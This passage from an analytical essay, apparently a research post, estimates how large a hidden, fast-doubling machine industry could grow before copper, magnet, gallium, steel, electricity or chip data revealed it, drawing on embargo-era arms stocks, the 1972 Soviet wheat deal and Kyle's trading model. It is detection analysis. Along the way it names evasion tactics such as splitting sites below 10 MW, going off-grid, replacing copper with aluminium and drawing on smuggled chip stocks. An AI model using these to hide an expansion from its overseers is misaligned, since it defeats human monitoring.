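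The study had no list of smugglers, so it used corruption in a company's home country as a rough guide to how easily the company could break an embargo. When fighting increased, shares in companies from less corrupt countries fell by an average of 0.42 percent, while shares in companies from more corrupt countries rose by 0.73 percent. (These averages include events that reduced fighting, with the sign of the price change reversed.) Shares moved in the predicted direction in 14 of the 18 events for the less corrupt group and 13 for the more corrupt group. If rises and falls were equally likely, results at least this good would occur by chance about 1.5 and 5 percent of the time, respectively.

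Two checks make it less likely that luck or general demand for arms shares explains the result. The economists repeated the calculation for 396 other dates before and after the events, and only one produced as large a difference between the two groups. They also looked at conflicts with no embargo, where the two groups reacted alike. If the shares had risen because armies would have to replace used weapons, the difference should have appeared there too.

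These price movements are good evidence that investors expected some companies in corrupt countries to profit from embargoed wars. They are weaker evidence that the companies did profit, because misinformed investors would have moved prices in the same way. A company might also have sold to a middleman who broke the embargo.

The method is even weaker at identifying individual offenders. The difference between the groups was 1.15 percentage points, worth about $1.7 million for a typical company in the more corrupt countries, and ordinary news can easily move a single share price by that much. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also tested companies one at a time. Across about 1,800 combinations of a company and an event, they found about 150 reactions in the suspicious direction that were statistically significant at the 10 percent level. If that threshold covered rises and falls equally, chance alone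 would have produced about 90 of these even if every company were honest.

When the economists required at least two significant reactions in the same conflict, 23 cases remained, involving 19 companies. They didn't name the companies, and they suggest using the method only to choose targets for investigation. United Nations investigators had not named any company in the sample either, so the economists had no independent list to check the 19 against.

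An investigator looking for a hidden factory would also need events like coups, which are public and have a predictable effect on the demand for weapons. The nearest equivalent might be a surprise export ban, which should lower a supplier's share price more than expected if the supplier has a large secret customer. That would work only if some investors knew about the customer.

### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

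In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union bought more than a quarter of the American wheat crop, and the price hardly reacted for about a month. The Soviet grain agency, Exportkhleb, sent a small team of buyers to Washington. John Fialka reported in the Washington Star that they telephoned four large grain companies from a hotel on 29 June. They then met each company separately. According to World Perspectives' *Catching Up on Exports Sales*, officials knew the buyers were in the country and soon heard of some sales, but exporters treated the details as confidential.

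The reason for buying was public. CIA's *Washington Star Articles, 'Big Soviet Wheat Deal,' Parts 1 and 2* (1972), an internal memo that otherwise praised Fialka's chronology, pointed out that an unclassified American report of 26 June had said a third of the Soviet winter grain was lost. The report had also warned of additional wheat purchases. Nobody outside the Soviet team knew how much it was buying.

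Cargill, one of the sellers, gave its account to the U.S. House of Representatives that September. At the first meeting, on 1 July, the buyers talked only about corn and barley. They first raised wheat on 10 July, and Cargill sold them a million tons. Its chief negotiator visited them on 20 July and came away thinking they had finished buying. They returned eleven days later and bought another million tons. Cargill had asked them to commit to a limit on their total American purchases of the main type of wheat, but they refused.

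The other sellers had their own pieces of the total. GAO's *Exporters’ Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, an audit for Congress, lists 196.6 million bushels from Continental Grain, 82.7 million from Louis Dreyfus, 73.5 million from Cargill, and between 20 and 33 million from each of three smaller sellers. Continental, the largest, could therefore see less than half of the 428 million bushels in its own contracts. The audit also gives daily prices for wheat delivered to a ship:

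| Date in 1972 | Event | Price per bushel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | First known sale to the Soviet buyers | $1.69 |
| 12 July | Cargill signs its first contract | $1.77 |
| 20 July | Cargill thinks the buying is over | $1.78 |
| 31 July | The buyers return to Cargill | $1.80 |
| 7 August | | $2.05 |
| 22 September | The government suspends its export subsidy | $2.44 |

The wheat price rose by about 6 percent between 5 and 31 July, then by 14 percent in a week. It moved late partly because the exporters sold wheat they didn't yet own. The day before the first sale, the five companies that let auditors examine their records had promised customers 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. They agreed on fixed prices with the Soviet buyers first, then looked for wheat until late September. Even an exporter that guessed what was coming couldn't have bet much on it, because the law limited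 its speculative holdings of wheat futures, which are contracts for later delivery, to 2 million bushels.

The American government also shielded the buyers from the price increases their purchases caused. It paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a target export price of about $1.63, and it held that target until August. As the domestic price climbed, taxpayers covered much of the increase, and the year's subsidies came to $316 million instead of the planned $67 million. A secret buyer in another market can't count on such a subsidy. Without it, exporters would probably have asked the Soviet team for more money on later orders, and other traders might have noticed sooner.

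Fialka reports that the story came out in August, after a trade publication received calls from a "John Smith" who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. Even then, traders underestimated how much prices would rise. Luttrell (1973), in *The Russian Wheat Deal*, found that on 15 August buyers could still contract for wheat to be delivered the following May at $1.85 a bushel, but wheat cost $2.71 when May came. By August 1973 the price had almost tripled in a year, but poor harvests elsewhere, a shortage of Peruvian fish meal for animal feed and changes in exchange rates had all contributed, so nobody could have worked out the size of the Soviet purchases from the price alone.

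Records could have given a better warning than prices. Large traders already filed weekly reports of their wheat holdings and commitments with an office of the Department of Agriculture, but the officials running the subsidy didn't receive them. GAO concluded that proper use of these reports would have alerted the department sooner. From October 1973, exporters had to report their foreign sales every week. Soviet buyers later evaded closer American monitoring by spreading their orders more widely. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* describes how they secretly contracted for 18 to 20 million tons from Australia, Canada, India and the United States before the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev disclosed a poor harvest.

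### Why small orders hide a buyer

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, gives the standard mathematical account of how a trader with a secret should buy. In the model, one insider knows what a share is really worth. Other people, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of everyone's orders. They can't tell which orders come from the insider, so they raise the price a little whenever there is more buying than selling:

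price = starting price + λ × (insider's order + random orders)

λ (lambda) is how much one extra unit of buying raises the price. Suppose the insider knows that the share is worth $20 more than the starting price and can trade only once. The expected profit is order × ($20 − λ × order), which is largest when the order equals $10 ÷ λ. An order of that size raises the price by $10 on average, half of the $20 gap. The insider doesn't buy more because a bigger order would make every share in it more expensive.

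Over many rounds of trading, the insider does better by placing a small order in each round. Any single order is then hard to distinguish from the random ones. But the random orders partly cancel out, while the insider's are all in the same direction. Suppose the random orders typically come to 100 units of net purchases or sales a day, and a hidden buyer adds 10 units of purchases. The random total grows only with the square root of time, so after 100 days it is typically 1,000 units, and the hidden purchases also total 1,000. After 400 days, the hidden purchases are twice the typical random total.

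This is why the secret eventually gets into the price. In the continuous-trading version of the model, Kyle found that the information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected by the end of trading. A quarter of the way through, the price has on average moved a quarter of the distance to the true value. The model also implies that if noise traders double their orders, the insider can double its own without changing how fast the price moves, so a busier market can hide a larger buyer.

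The result holds only if there is one insider. If two rivals know the secret, each hurries to buy before the other, and the price adjusts almost at once. The Soviet team came close to being the only insider, because it told each company little and nobody else knew the total. A buyer that works through many middlemen takes a greater risk, since any of them could work out the plan and start buying for themselves.

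Kyle's insider buys for profit and has no reason to continue once the price reaches the share's true value. A hidden factory would keep buying because it needs the goods, and its orders would probably grow. If they doubled every year while ordinary trading stayed the same, they would stand out from that trading sooner than steady purchases would.

### How far a purchase moves a price

For a commodity such as copper, the effect of extra demand depends on how producers and other customers respond. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Say a hidden buyer adds *d* percent to world demand and the price rises by *p* percent. Producers then supply more, by *p* times the supply elasticity. Other customers buy less, by *p* times the demand elasticity (ignoring its minus sign). Together these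 two responses have to free up the *d* percent that the hidden buyer takes, so:

percentage change in price = percentage change in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If copper's supply and demand elasticities add up to 0.3 in absolute value, extra demand of 1 percent raises the price by 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3 percent. The world uses roughly 27 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so 1 percent is about 270,000 tonnes. A 3 percent rise would be too small to distinguish from copper's normal yearly price changes. For example, the average price rose from about $6,200 a tonne in 2020 to $9,300 in 2021, then fell by about 5 percent the next year. An observer therefore couldn't use the copper price to detect a machine industry that needed 1 percent of the world's copper.

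A buyer who spread its purchases over several years would be even harder to notice. Elasticities are low over a few months, because opening a mine takes years and factories can't quickly redesign their products. Over several years, both sides can adjust. If the elasticities then add up to 1, the same extra 1 percent of demand raises the price by only 1 percent. Traders can also soften a sudden rise by selling some of the copper they hold.

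An analyst could use the formula in reverse to estimate hidden demand from an unexplained price rise, but the estimate would be imprecise because the elasticities are uncertain. If they add up to between 0.2 and 0.6, a 10 percent price rise could mean 2 to 6 percent extra demand. A machine industry that doubled every year would take more than a year and a half to grow from the low end of that range to the high end.

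### Memory chips and power stations

Demand from the AI build-out has moved some prices much further, although the buyers announced it openly. In October 2025 OpenAI, Samsung and SK Hynix published plans to increase memory production, with a target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month, or about two-fifths of world output by common estimates. Other companies were also buying memory for AI data centres. Reuters reported that Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte memory module rose 60 percent, from $149 in September to $239 in November. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise another 55 to 60 percent in a single quarter.

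Most of the wafers in that target were for future production, so customers were partly reacting to expected shortages, much as investors in lithium had reacted to expected orders. The increase also spread to the ordinary memory in laptops and phones, because manufacturers had shifted capacity from it to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. An analyst looking for a hidden buyer would therefore have to watch the prices of goods that share a production line with the ones the buyer needs.

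Electricity capacity prices reacted even more strongly. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 American states, uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when needed. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year and $329.17 for the year after that. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for the year starting in June 2025 to data centres, including some that were only forecast. Plant closures and new rules for counting each plant's capacity also raised the price.

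Capacity is an extreme case of low elasticity. Developers need years to build a power station, and households barely notice the auction price. If the elasticities added up to 0.05, 2 percent more demand would raise the price by 40 percent, though the formula is less reliable for changes this large, and PJM sets part of its demand by rule. The $329.17 price was also the highest the rules allowed. Once a price reaches its cap, further demand appears only as a shortage. The next auction also reached its cap, $333.44, and fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's target.

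The monitor could separate the effect of data centres because utilities had included them in their forecasts. PJM uses such forecasts to decide how much capacity to buy, so a secret user that nobody had forecast would not have affected the auction until its consumption appeared in the figures. Even then, analysts might have blamed the plant closures for the rise in prices.

Prices are most sensitive to extra demand in markets where producers can't expand quickly, such as memory chips. But memory chips have only three large producers, and asking them who their customers are would be quicker than inferring them from the price. The price would also have been little help in the autumn of 2025, because someone who quietly bought 1 percent of the world's memory chips might have added only a few percent to a rise of 60 percent.

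## How large could a machine industry grow before its demand stood out?

A hidden machine industry could probably grow to several million tonnes before it became noticeable in copper statistics. Someone with access to utility records or chip makers' sales records might notice it at between 50,000 and a million tonnes. These estimates come from a worked example because no such industry exists to measure, and some of them depend heavily on the example's assumptions.

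The example starts with a seed factory of 100 tonnes that doubles its mass every year. Each tonne of new machines contains 700 kilograms of steel and 100 kilograms of copper, takes 60 gigajoules of electricity to build, and needs one H100-equivalent to run. The industry buys all of this, so its closure is zero and its purchases are as visible as they could be. All of these numbers are illustrative. The industry builds 100 tonnes of machines in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, so for any material:

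purchases in the *n*th doubling = 100 tonnes × the material's share of the mass × 2^(*n*−1)

It therefore buys 10 tonnes of copper in the first doubling, 20 in the second and about 10,000 in the eleventh.

### Electricity records

Building the first 100 tonnes takes 6,000 gigajoules. Spread over a year, that is an average load of 0.19 megawatts, and the load doubles along with the industry:

| Doubling | Average load | Customers with similar loads |
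|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |
| Fourth | 1.5 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| Seventh | 12 MW | Data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| Fourteenth | 1,600 MW | The largest AI data centres |

The first three comparisons draw on Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider searching utility records for hidden computing facilities. They would look for a large load that hardly changes between day and night, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Machines that never stop working would have this kind of load, but refrigerators and telephone exchanges do too. A 0.1-megawatt load would also be unremarkable among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

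At 10 megawatts the list of possible users is much shorter, though the load still doesn't identify its user. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Inspectors could visit each of these sites, although they would also have to check smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. At 1 megawatt there could be up to 30,000 data centres to check, as well as hospitals and hotels.

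A load that doubles every year for six years is also more unusual than a steady load of 12 megawatts. The owner could hide the growth by opening new sites, but this becomes laborious. Keeping every site below 10 megawatts would take two sites in the seventh doubling, 156 in the fourteenth and more than 600 in the sixteenth.

A bigger weakness of utility records is that somebody has to hand them over, and a government hiding its own program could tell the utility not to. The owner could also generate power off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this may soon look normal because policies encourage data centres to supply their own electricity. An off-grid industry would still have to buy turbines and fuel, or solar panels, which would leave records with other suppliers.

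By the sixteenth doubling, the industry would draw an average of 6.2 gigawatts. That is nearly twice the 3.3 gigawatts of the largest planned data centre in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. Based on Epoch's country comparisons, 6.2 gigawatts is about 0.5 percent of China's average power generation and nearly a fifth of Britain's. The industry would therefore be much easier to hide in a large country with many new data centres than in a small one.

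The figure of 60 gigajoules per new tonne could be too low or too high. If it leaves out the power that runs the chips, at about a kilowatt each, the true total is around 105 gigajoules, and the load passes 10 megawatts one doubling sooner. But if the industry buys finished steel and copper, its suppliers do the smelting and use much of the energy. If it used only 10 gigajoules per tonne on its own sites, its load would not pass 10 megawatts until the tenth doubling.

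### Chips

After seven doublings, the industry would own 12,800 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 or more if nobody is deliberately hiding them. This detection relies mainly on satellite images, however, and a machine industry might spread its chips among thousands of machines instead of putting them in one building. Sales records are much less sensitive. Investigators still can't trace about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, which is as many as the industry would own after nine doublings.

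The industry's stock passes a million after about 13 doublings. Koopmanschap and Barten leave about that many unaccounted for, so the industry could probably not hide many more today. After 16 doublings it would need 6.6 million, about a third of the world's current stock.

Chips would also account for most of the spending. At $30,000 each, the industry would spend $3 million on them in the first doubling, about $12 billion in the thirteenth and $98 billion in the sixteenth. At 2025 prices, the copper for the sixteenth doubling would cost only about $3 billion. Few organisations could spend $98 billion in a year without their lenders or shareholders asking what it was for, though chips will presumably be much cheaper by then.

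That qualification applies to the million-chip threshold as well, because an industry that doubles every year takes 13 years to reach it. If the world's stock grew to 200 million chips in the meantime and the same proportion remained unaccounted for, the industry could hide about 10 million, which it would not need until after the sixteenth doubling. The assumption of one chip per tonne is also little more than a guess. A tonne of humanoid robots might need more than ten, while a steel press might need none. If cheaper processors that no export control covers were good enough, investigators tracking AI chips would not see the industry.

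### Copper

Flanagan (2026), in the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Copper*, puts world refined copper output at 29 million tonnes in 2025. The industry's purchases first exceed 1 percent of that in its sixteenth doubling, when it grows from 3.3 million tonnes and buys about 328,000 tonnes of copper. This extra demand would raise the copper price by about 3 percent, according to the rough formula for price effects.

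Even 1 percent is less than the uncertainty in the published figures. Flanagan rounds the 2025 total to the nearest million tonnes, which alone could put it off by up to 500,000 tonnes. Metalnomist's *Global Refined Copper Surplus Expands as Smelter Output Outpaces Demand* (2026) gives 28.54 million tonnes, which rounds to Flanagan's figure.

The International Copper Study Group (ICSG), an intergovernmental body, publishes a world balance that subtracts copper use from copper production. According to JM Financial, its preliminary figure for 2025 was a surplus of about 380,000 tonnes, more than the industry would buy in its sixteenth doubling. The balance also moves around a lot:

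- In October 2025 the group forecast a deficit of 150,000 tonnes for 2026, and by April it expected a surplus of 96,000, according to Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026). The change is equal to 0.8 percent of world output.
- SMM's *ICSG* reports a surplus of 396,000 tonnes for the first quarter of 2026, but Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day* (2026) gives only 131,000 for the first half. Unless the group revised the earlier figure, the second quarter had a deficit of about 265,000.

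China uses about 58 percent of the world's refined copper, and the way its demand is calculated would hide a secret factory's purchases. Metal Radar (2026) explains that the group calculates Chinese demand as production plus net imports, adjusted only for changes in stocks at the Shanghai exchange. The factory's copper would therefore count as ordinary Chinese demand, as does any metal that the state reserve or private traders store. In other countries, copper that a hidden buyer took without reporting its use would tend to appear as a surplus that no warehouse held.

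Something similar happened openly in the United States in 2025, probably for an innocent reason. Flanagan estimates that refined copper imports rose from 903,000 to 1.7 million tonnes that year, while uncertainty about tariffs was driving up the American price. Known stocks rose by 327,000 tonnes, almost exactly what the example industry buys in its sixteenth doubling. The gap between the copper that factories reported using and the amount implied by production, trade and stock figures also grew, from 280,000 to 500,000 tonnes. Some of the gap comes from scrap, and traders' private warehouses, which the stock figures leave out, could explain much of the increase. But the increase is also larger than the 164,000 tonnes that an American machine industry would buy in its fifteenth doubling, so it could hide those purchases.

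As the industry kept growing, its copper purchases would eventually exceed this noise. It would buy 655,000 tonnes in the seventeenth doubling and 1.3 million in the eighteenth. The larger amount is 4.5 percent of world output and more than three times the 2025 surplus, and analysts would have trouble attributing it to rounding errors or traders' stocks. Copper statistics would therefore be more likely to reveal the industry in the seventeenth or eighteenth doubling than in the sixteenth.

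### Magnets and gallium

The industry's demand might be easier to detect in a smaller market, where the same tonnage is a larger share. Electric motors in robots often use neodymium magnets, which are mostly iron, with neodymium, one or two other rare earth metals, and a little boron. Argus' *China's Lens to expand humanoid robot capacity* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot typically needs 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, or about 6 percent of the mass of a 60-kilogram robot. If such robots made up a twelfth of the industry's mass, and nothing else in it used magnets, magnets would be about 0.5 percent of the total.

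MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts world sales of neodymium magnets at 315,000 tonnes in 2025. The industry's purchases would pass 1 percent of that in the fourteenth doubling, two doublings earlier than for copper. But the same seller's *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036* puts demand for all rare-earth magnets at about 385,000 tonnes. Neodymium magnets make up most of that market, so the 70,000-tonne gap is probably mostly disagreement between the two estimates. The industry's purchases would not exceed that gap until the nineteenth doubling.

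The International Energy Agency's report *Rare earth elements* supports the lower figure. It counts 194,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024, about half of them in magnets. Since neodymium magnets are roughly 30 percent rare earth by weight, that implies about 320,000 tonnes of magnets.

International trade in magnets is much smaller and has better records. The IEA reports that China made 94 percent of the world's sintered magnets, the main type, in 2024, so a buyer elsewhere would probably depend on Chinese exports. China exported 58,152 tonnes of rare earth magnets that year, according to customs data cited in Adamas Intelligence's *Record rare earth magnet exports from China in 2024*. The industry's purchases would first exceed 1 percent of that total in the twelfth doubling, when it would buy about 1,000 tonnes. Ten countries took 73 percent of the exports, leaving less than 16,000 tonnes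 for all the others. An extra 1,000 tonnes could easily double the imports of one of those smaller buyers.

China would be best able to track these purchases. Since April 2025 it has required export licences for magnets containing certain heavy rare earths, so its officials may see the buyer's name and stated use for the magnets. They might see less in future, because China has begun giving selected exporters general licences.

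Heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, are even scarcer, and the United States imports only about 100 tonnes of them a year. American customs has no separate code for any of them (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). USGS has to estimate imports from private shipping records, so anyone without those records could miss a large increase.

Gallium, a minor metal used in some power electronics, has an even smaller market. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, puts world primary output at 900 tonnes in 2025, 99 percent of it from China. If the industry needs 10 grams of gallium per tonne of machines, which is purely a guess, its demand passes 1 percent of world output in the fifteenth doubling, when it buys 16 tonnes. The published total for gallium, too, is uncertain by more than 1 percent. Dair (2025), in *Gallium*, put 2024 output at 760 tonnes, and a year later Schnebele revised it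 to 848, an increase of 12 percent.

Some thin markets would react more than others to a new buyer. Gallium producers can make about 1,700 tonnes a year, almost twice their current output, so they could probably fill the order without much of a price rise. Producers of magnet metals have less flexibility because rare earths are mined together, and a mine can't produce more dysprosium without producing more of the other rare earths. The market for yttrium, another rare earth, is so small that even modest changes in consumption can move the price disproportionately, according to the IEA. But recent jumps in rare earth prices were publicly attributed to China's export controls, and a hidden buyer's effect would have been hard to separate from the effect of those controls.

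Even in a small market, a machine industry's purchases of a material stand out only if the industry uses much more of it, relative to its other inputs, than the rest of the world does. By that standard, magnets are a better indicator than copper, and copper is much better than steel.

### How many doublings remain

World crude steel output was 1,849 million tonnes in 2025, according to worldsteel (2026), the steel industry's association. If each tonne of machines takes 700 kilograms of steel, the machine industry would use that much in a year during its twenty-sixth doubling. Once it buys 1 percent of the world's copper, about ten doublings remain before its steel use reaches that level. That gives ten years of warning if the industry doubles yearly and ten months if it doubles monthly. Monthly doubling would be far faster than present-day technology is estimated to allow, which is about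 one doubling a year.

Ordinary markets could not supply all ten doublings. The industry would need all of today's copper output about 6.6 doublings after passing 1 percent of it, and further growth would depend on new mines or on using aluminium instead. By the time it used as much steel as the whole world does today, it would need nine times today's copper output.

Doubling faster makes the industry stand out at a smaller size, because it has to buy more in a given time. An industry that doubles in a year buys its own starting weight in inputs that year. One that doubles in a month buys its starting weight that month, which is an annual rate 12 times as high. It therefore passes each threshold for purchases or power when it is a twelfth of the size, or about 3.6 doublings earlier:

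| Threshold | Yearly doubling: passed in | Mass when that doubling begins | Monthly doubling: passed in | Mass when that doubling begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW of electricity | 7th | 6,400 t | 4th | 800 t |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 14th | 820,000 t | 14th | 820,000 t |
| 1% of neodymium magnets | 14th | 820,000 t | 11th | 100,000 t |
| 1% of gallium | 15th | 1.6 million t | 11th | 100,000 t |
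| 1% of refined copper | 16th | 3.3 million t | 13th | 410,000 t |
| 1% of steel | 20th | 52 million t | 16th | 3.3 million t |
| All of today's steel output | 26th | 3.4 billion t | 23rd | 420 million t |

Outsiders can detect the faster industry at a smaller size, but this gives them no extra doublings of warning, because the industry also reaches the world's steel output at a twelfth of the size. The copper and steel thresholds are still about ten doublings apart, and each doubling now takes a month. Chips give fewer doublings of warning than before, because the million-chip threshold is a stock, which the industry reaches at the same size however fast it grows. The number of doublings between that threshold and the steel threshold falls from about 12 to about 9.

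### Which assumptions matter

Doubling or halving the amount of an input needed per tonne makes the industry cross that input's threshold one doubling earlier or later, and a tenfold change shifts the crossing by 3.3 doublings. Small errors in the example's figures therefore matter fairly little. The size of the seed factory matters even less. A 1,000-tonne seed would reach every threshold 3.3 doublings sooner after it started, but the industry would be the same size at that point and have the same number of doublings left. Growth in the rest of the economy also has a small effect. If copper output rose by 2 percent a year, the industry would pass the copper threshold less than half a doubling later.

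The ten doublings of warning from copper are the most fragile result. They depend on the industry using 14 tonnes of copper for every 100 tonnes of steel, while the world produces only about 1.6. If the industry used the two metals in the same proportions as everyone else, it would pass 1 percent of both at the same time, leaving 6.6 doublings of warning. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could move toward those proportions by replacing copper with aluminium in power cables and much electrical equipment.

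The errors in the copper balance suggest that analysts would need to see purchases above 1 percent of world output to be sure, which would shorten the warning further. If they needed 5 percent, 7.5 doublings would remain in the original example, and only 4.3 for an industry with the world's ordinary mix of metals.

Steel production data would do little to reveal such an industry. Worldsteel's monthly figures cover 70 countries and omit about 46 million tonnes of annual output, and it has to estimate annual figures for many countries, including Russia and Iran. The example industry would use 37 million tonnes of steel in its twentieth doubling, about as much as world output fell between 2024 and 2025.

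### Waiting for the statistics

Analysts also have to wait for the figures. worldsteel published its numbers for December 2025 on 23 January. U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Imports for Consumption of Steel Products, December 2025* (2026) followed on 19 February, and the ICSG's copper balance for the first half of 2026 came out in its August bulletin. USGS's *Copper in May 2025* (2026) is dated March 2026. While these figures are on their way, the industry keeps growing:

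| Figures | Approximate delay | Doublings missed at yearly doubling | Doublings missed at monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World steel output | 3 weeks | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| American steel imports | 7 weeks | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| World copper balance | 2 months | 0.2 | 2 |
| American copper survey | 9–10 months | 0.8 | 9–10 |

If the industry doubles every year, these delays hardly matter, and errors in the figures are a bigger problem. Even the longest delay is shorter than one of the ten doublings, and analysts could wait for two or three more years of data to see whether an unexplained copper surplus kept growing.

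If the industry doubled every month, the American copper survey would arrive when the warning period was nearly or entirely over. Annual figures would be no better. On 6 February 2026, USGS published *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026), which it describes as the earliest comprehensive source of world mineral production for 2025. An industry that passed 1 percent of copper purchases in March 2025 would by January 2026 have been using steel as fast as the whole world does today, before the summary was published. The monthly surveys are not always available either; according to *Copper Statistics and Information*, USGS temporarily stopped posting them while it moved its data to a new platform.

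The ICSG's balance would leave about eight of the ten doublings. If analysts waited two more months for data to rule out a blip, about six would remain. Governments would then have six months to decide what to do, whereas Britain took roughly two years to restrict exports of the inverters it suspected were for Pakistan's centrifuges.

Utilities and chip makers have their own figures long before any statistical office publishes a total. They would also have reason to look earlier, since this industry would draw 10 megawatts about nine doublings before it bought 1 percent of the world's copper. If the industry doubled every month, only records like these would have much chance of giving a useful warning, and someone would have to check them about once a week.

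## Could a machine industry avoid buying on open markets?

A machine industry could probably avoid most open-market purchases, measured by weight, but not all of them. Designs for self-copying factories usually rely on outside suppliers for electronics and precision parts, and a growing industry would need more of these with every doubling. A state could supply much of the rest from its own mines and factories. During an industrial boom, a hidden project might go unnoticed because honest companies would be ordering the same machines.

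### Parts that a self-copying factory can't make

In 1980 a NASA team studied how a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the team's report, describes a 100-ton seed factory that would spend a year setting itself up and then make another 100 tons of its own parts each year from lunar soil. The team cited earlier studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure, the share of its needs a factory can supply itself, at 90 to 96 percent. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which are light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. But those studies covered factories that made other products, and a factory that copies itself also has to make its own tools.

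Full closure is hard to reach because every missing part requires a new machine, which has parts of its own that the factory may be unable to make. The list of parts stays finite only if making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list. The NASA team thought closure was achievable because human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. That is good evidence that a large enough economy can do it, but the team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size.

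Raw materials also become harder to supply as a factory approaches full closure. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of output. Closure above 90 percent took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a simplified factory that used 18 elements, and 2,984 for one that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The team therefore suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, but the best deposits of different metals are in different places, so a hidden industry would need several mines or would have to buy some of its metals.

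Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, reached a lower figure because they considered only technology that exists or soon could. They designed a 70-kilogram spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print metal parts. It could copy its mechanical components, which make up about 70 percent of its mass. Its chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers, power cables and the electrical parts of its motors would come from Earth. The first probe would carry spare sets of these for its copies, and copying would stop when the spares ran out. Machines that print electronics exist, but they weigh more than 100 kilograms and would be difficult to copy.

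Some engineers aim for full closure. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, argues that a self-copying factory must make all its own components and the tools to produce them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes doing this with machines simple enough to build from common lunar minerals, plus some asteroid material. But simple machines may be slow or clumsy, and an industry that gave up modern chips would have far less computing capacity. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that robots can install tanks, solar arrays and reactors well before they can make the active components, and it treats growth that relies on imported modules as a useful intermediate stage. A machine industry on Earth would probably start the same way.

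### How closure delays a purchase threshold

If an industry's closure stays constant, its purchases over any period are:

purchases = (1 − closure) × mass added

An industry that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes at 95 percent closure buys 50 tonnes of inputs instead of 1,000. It has to be 20 times as large before it buys as much as an industry that makes nothing for itself, and growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 doublings. At 99 percent closure it has to be 100 times as large, which takes about 6.6 doublings. In general:

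delay in doublings = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − closure))

The 100-tonne seed factory in the earlier example bought everything it used. If it made the same share of its copper as of everything else, the results would be:

| Closure | Delay, in doublings | Buys 1% of world copper in | Doublings left before it uses as much steel as the world makes today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16th doubling | 9.8 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 18th | 8.1 |
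| 90% | 3.3 | 20th | 6.5 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 21st | 5.5 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 23rd | 3.2 |

The last few percent of closure matter most, because outsiders lose one doubling of warning when an industry goes from 90 to 95 percent and another 2.3 when it goes from 95 to 99. An analyst who knew exactly what an industry bought, but not whether its closure was 90 or 99 percent, would be unsure of its size by a factor of ten.

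Higher closure also creates evidence, because an industry that smelts its own metal uses electricity that its suppliers would otherwise have used. In the earlier example, this could raise its load to 10 megawatts in the seventh doubling instead of the tenth.

### Chips and other last imports

A real industry would probably make nearly all of its steel and none of its chips, rather than 95 percent of everything, and this would make closure by mass misleading. A card carrying an H100 weighs a little over a kilogram. If the example industry bought one for each tonne of machines and made everything else, its closure would be about 99.9 percent. This would delay a threshold for total tonnage by about ten doublings, but it would not delay the chip thresholds or reduce spending on chips.

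Chips would also be among the last things the industry became able to make. The NASA design set aside about 3 tons of the seed for making electronics, which may have been reasonable for the chips of 1980. Today one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine weighs around 150 tonnes or more, which is more than the entire seed, and a chip plant needs a great deal of other equipment. The industry would also need a lot of electronics. Binder's longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), finds that electronics would make up 6.4 percent of output by value in the fastest-growing automated economy, almost six times their share of American output.

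So the last imports would include the goods that are easiest to trace back to a manufacturer. Even so, smuggling into China shows that investigators can count chips at the factory and still lose track of hundreds of thousands of them after the first sale. Other last imports, such as ball bearings, would be harder to follow. They are on NASA's list of vitamin parts, but so many companies make and buy them that an analyst would learn very little from a few extra tonnes.

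Like Borgue and Hein's probe, an industry might run on a stock of chips that its owner already had. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would let the example industry double 12.7 times. Its chip purchases would show no upward trend while it grew, and the evidence would be an old shortfall in someone's records. Once it reached 660,000 tonnes, the industry would have to start buying chips again or manage with fewer chips per tonne.

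### Supply from a state's own mines and factories

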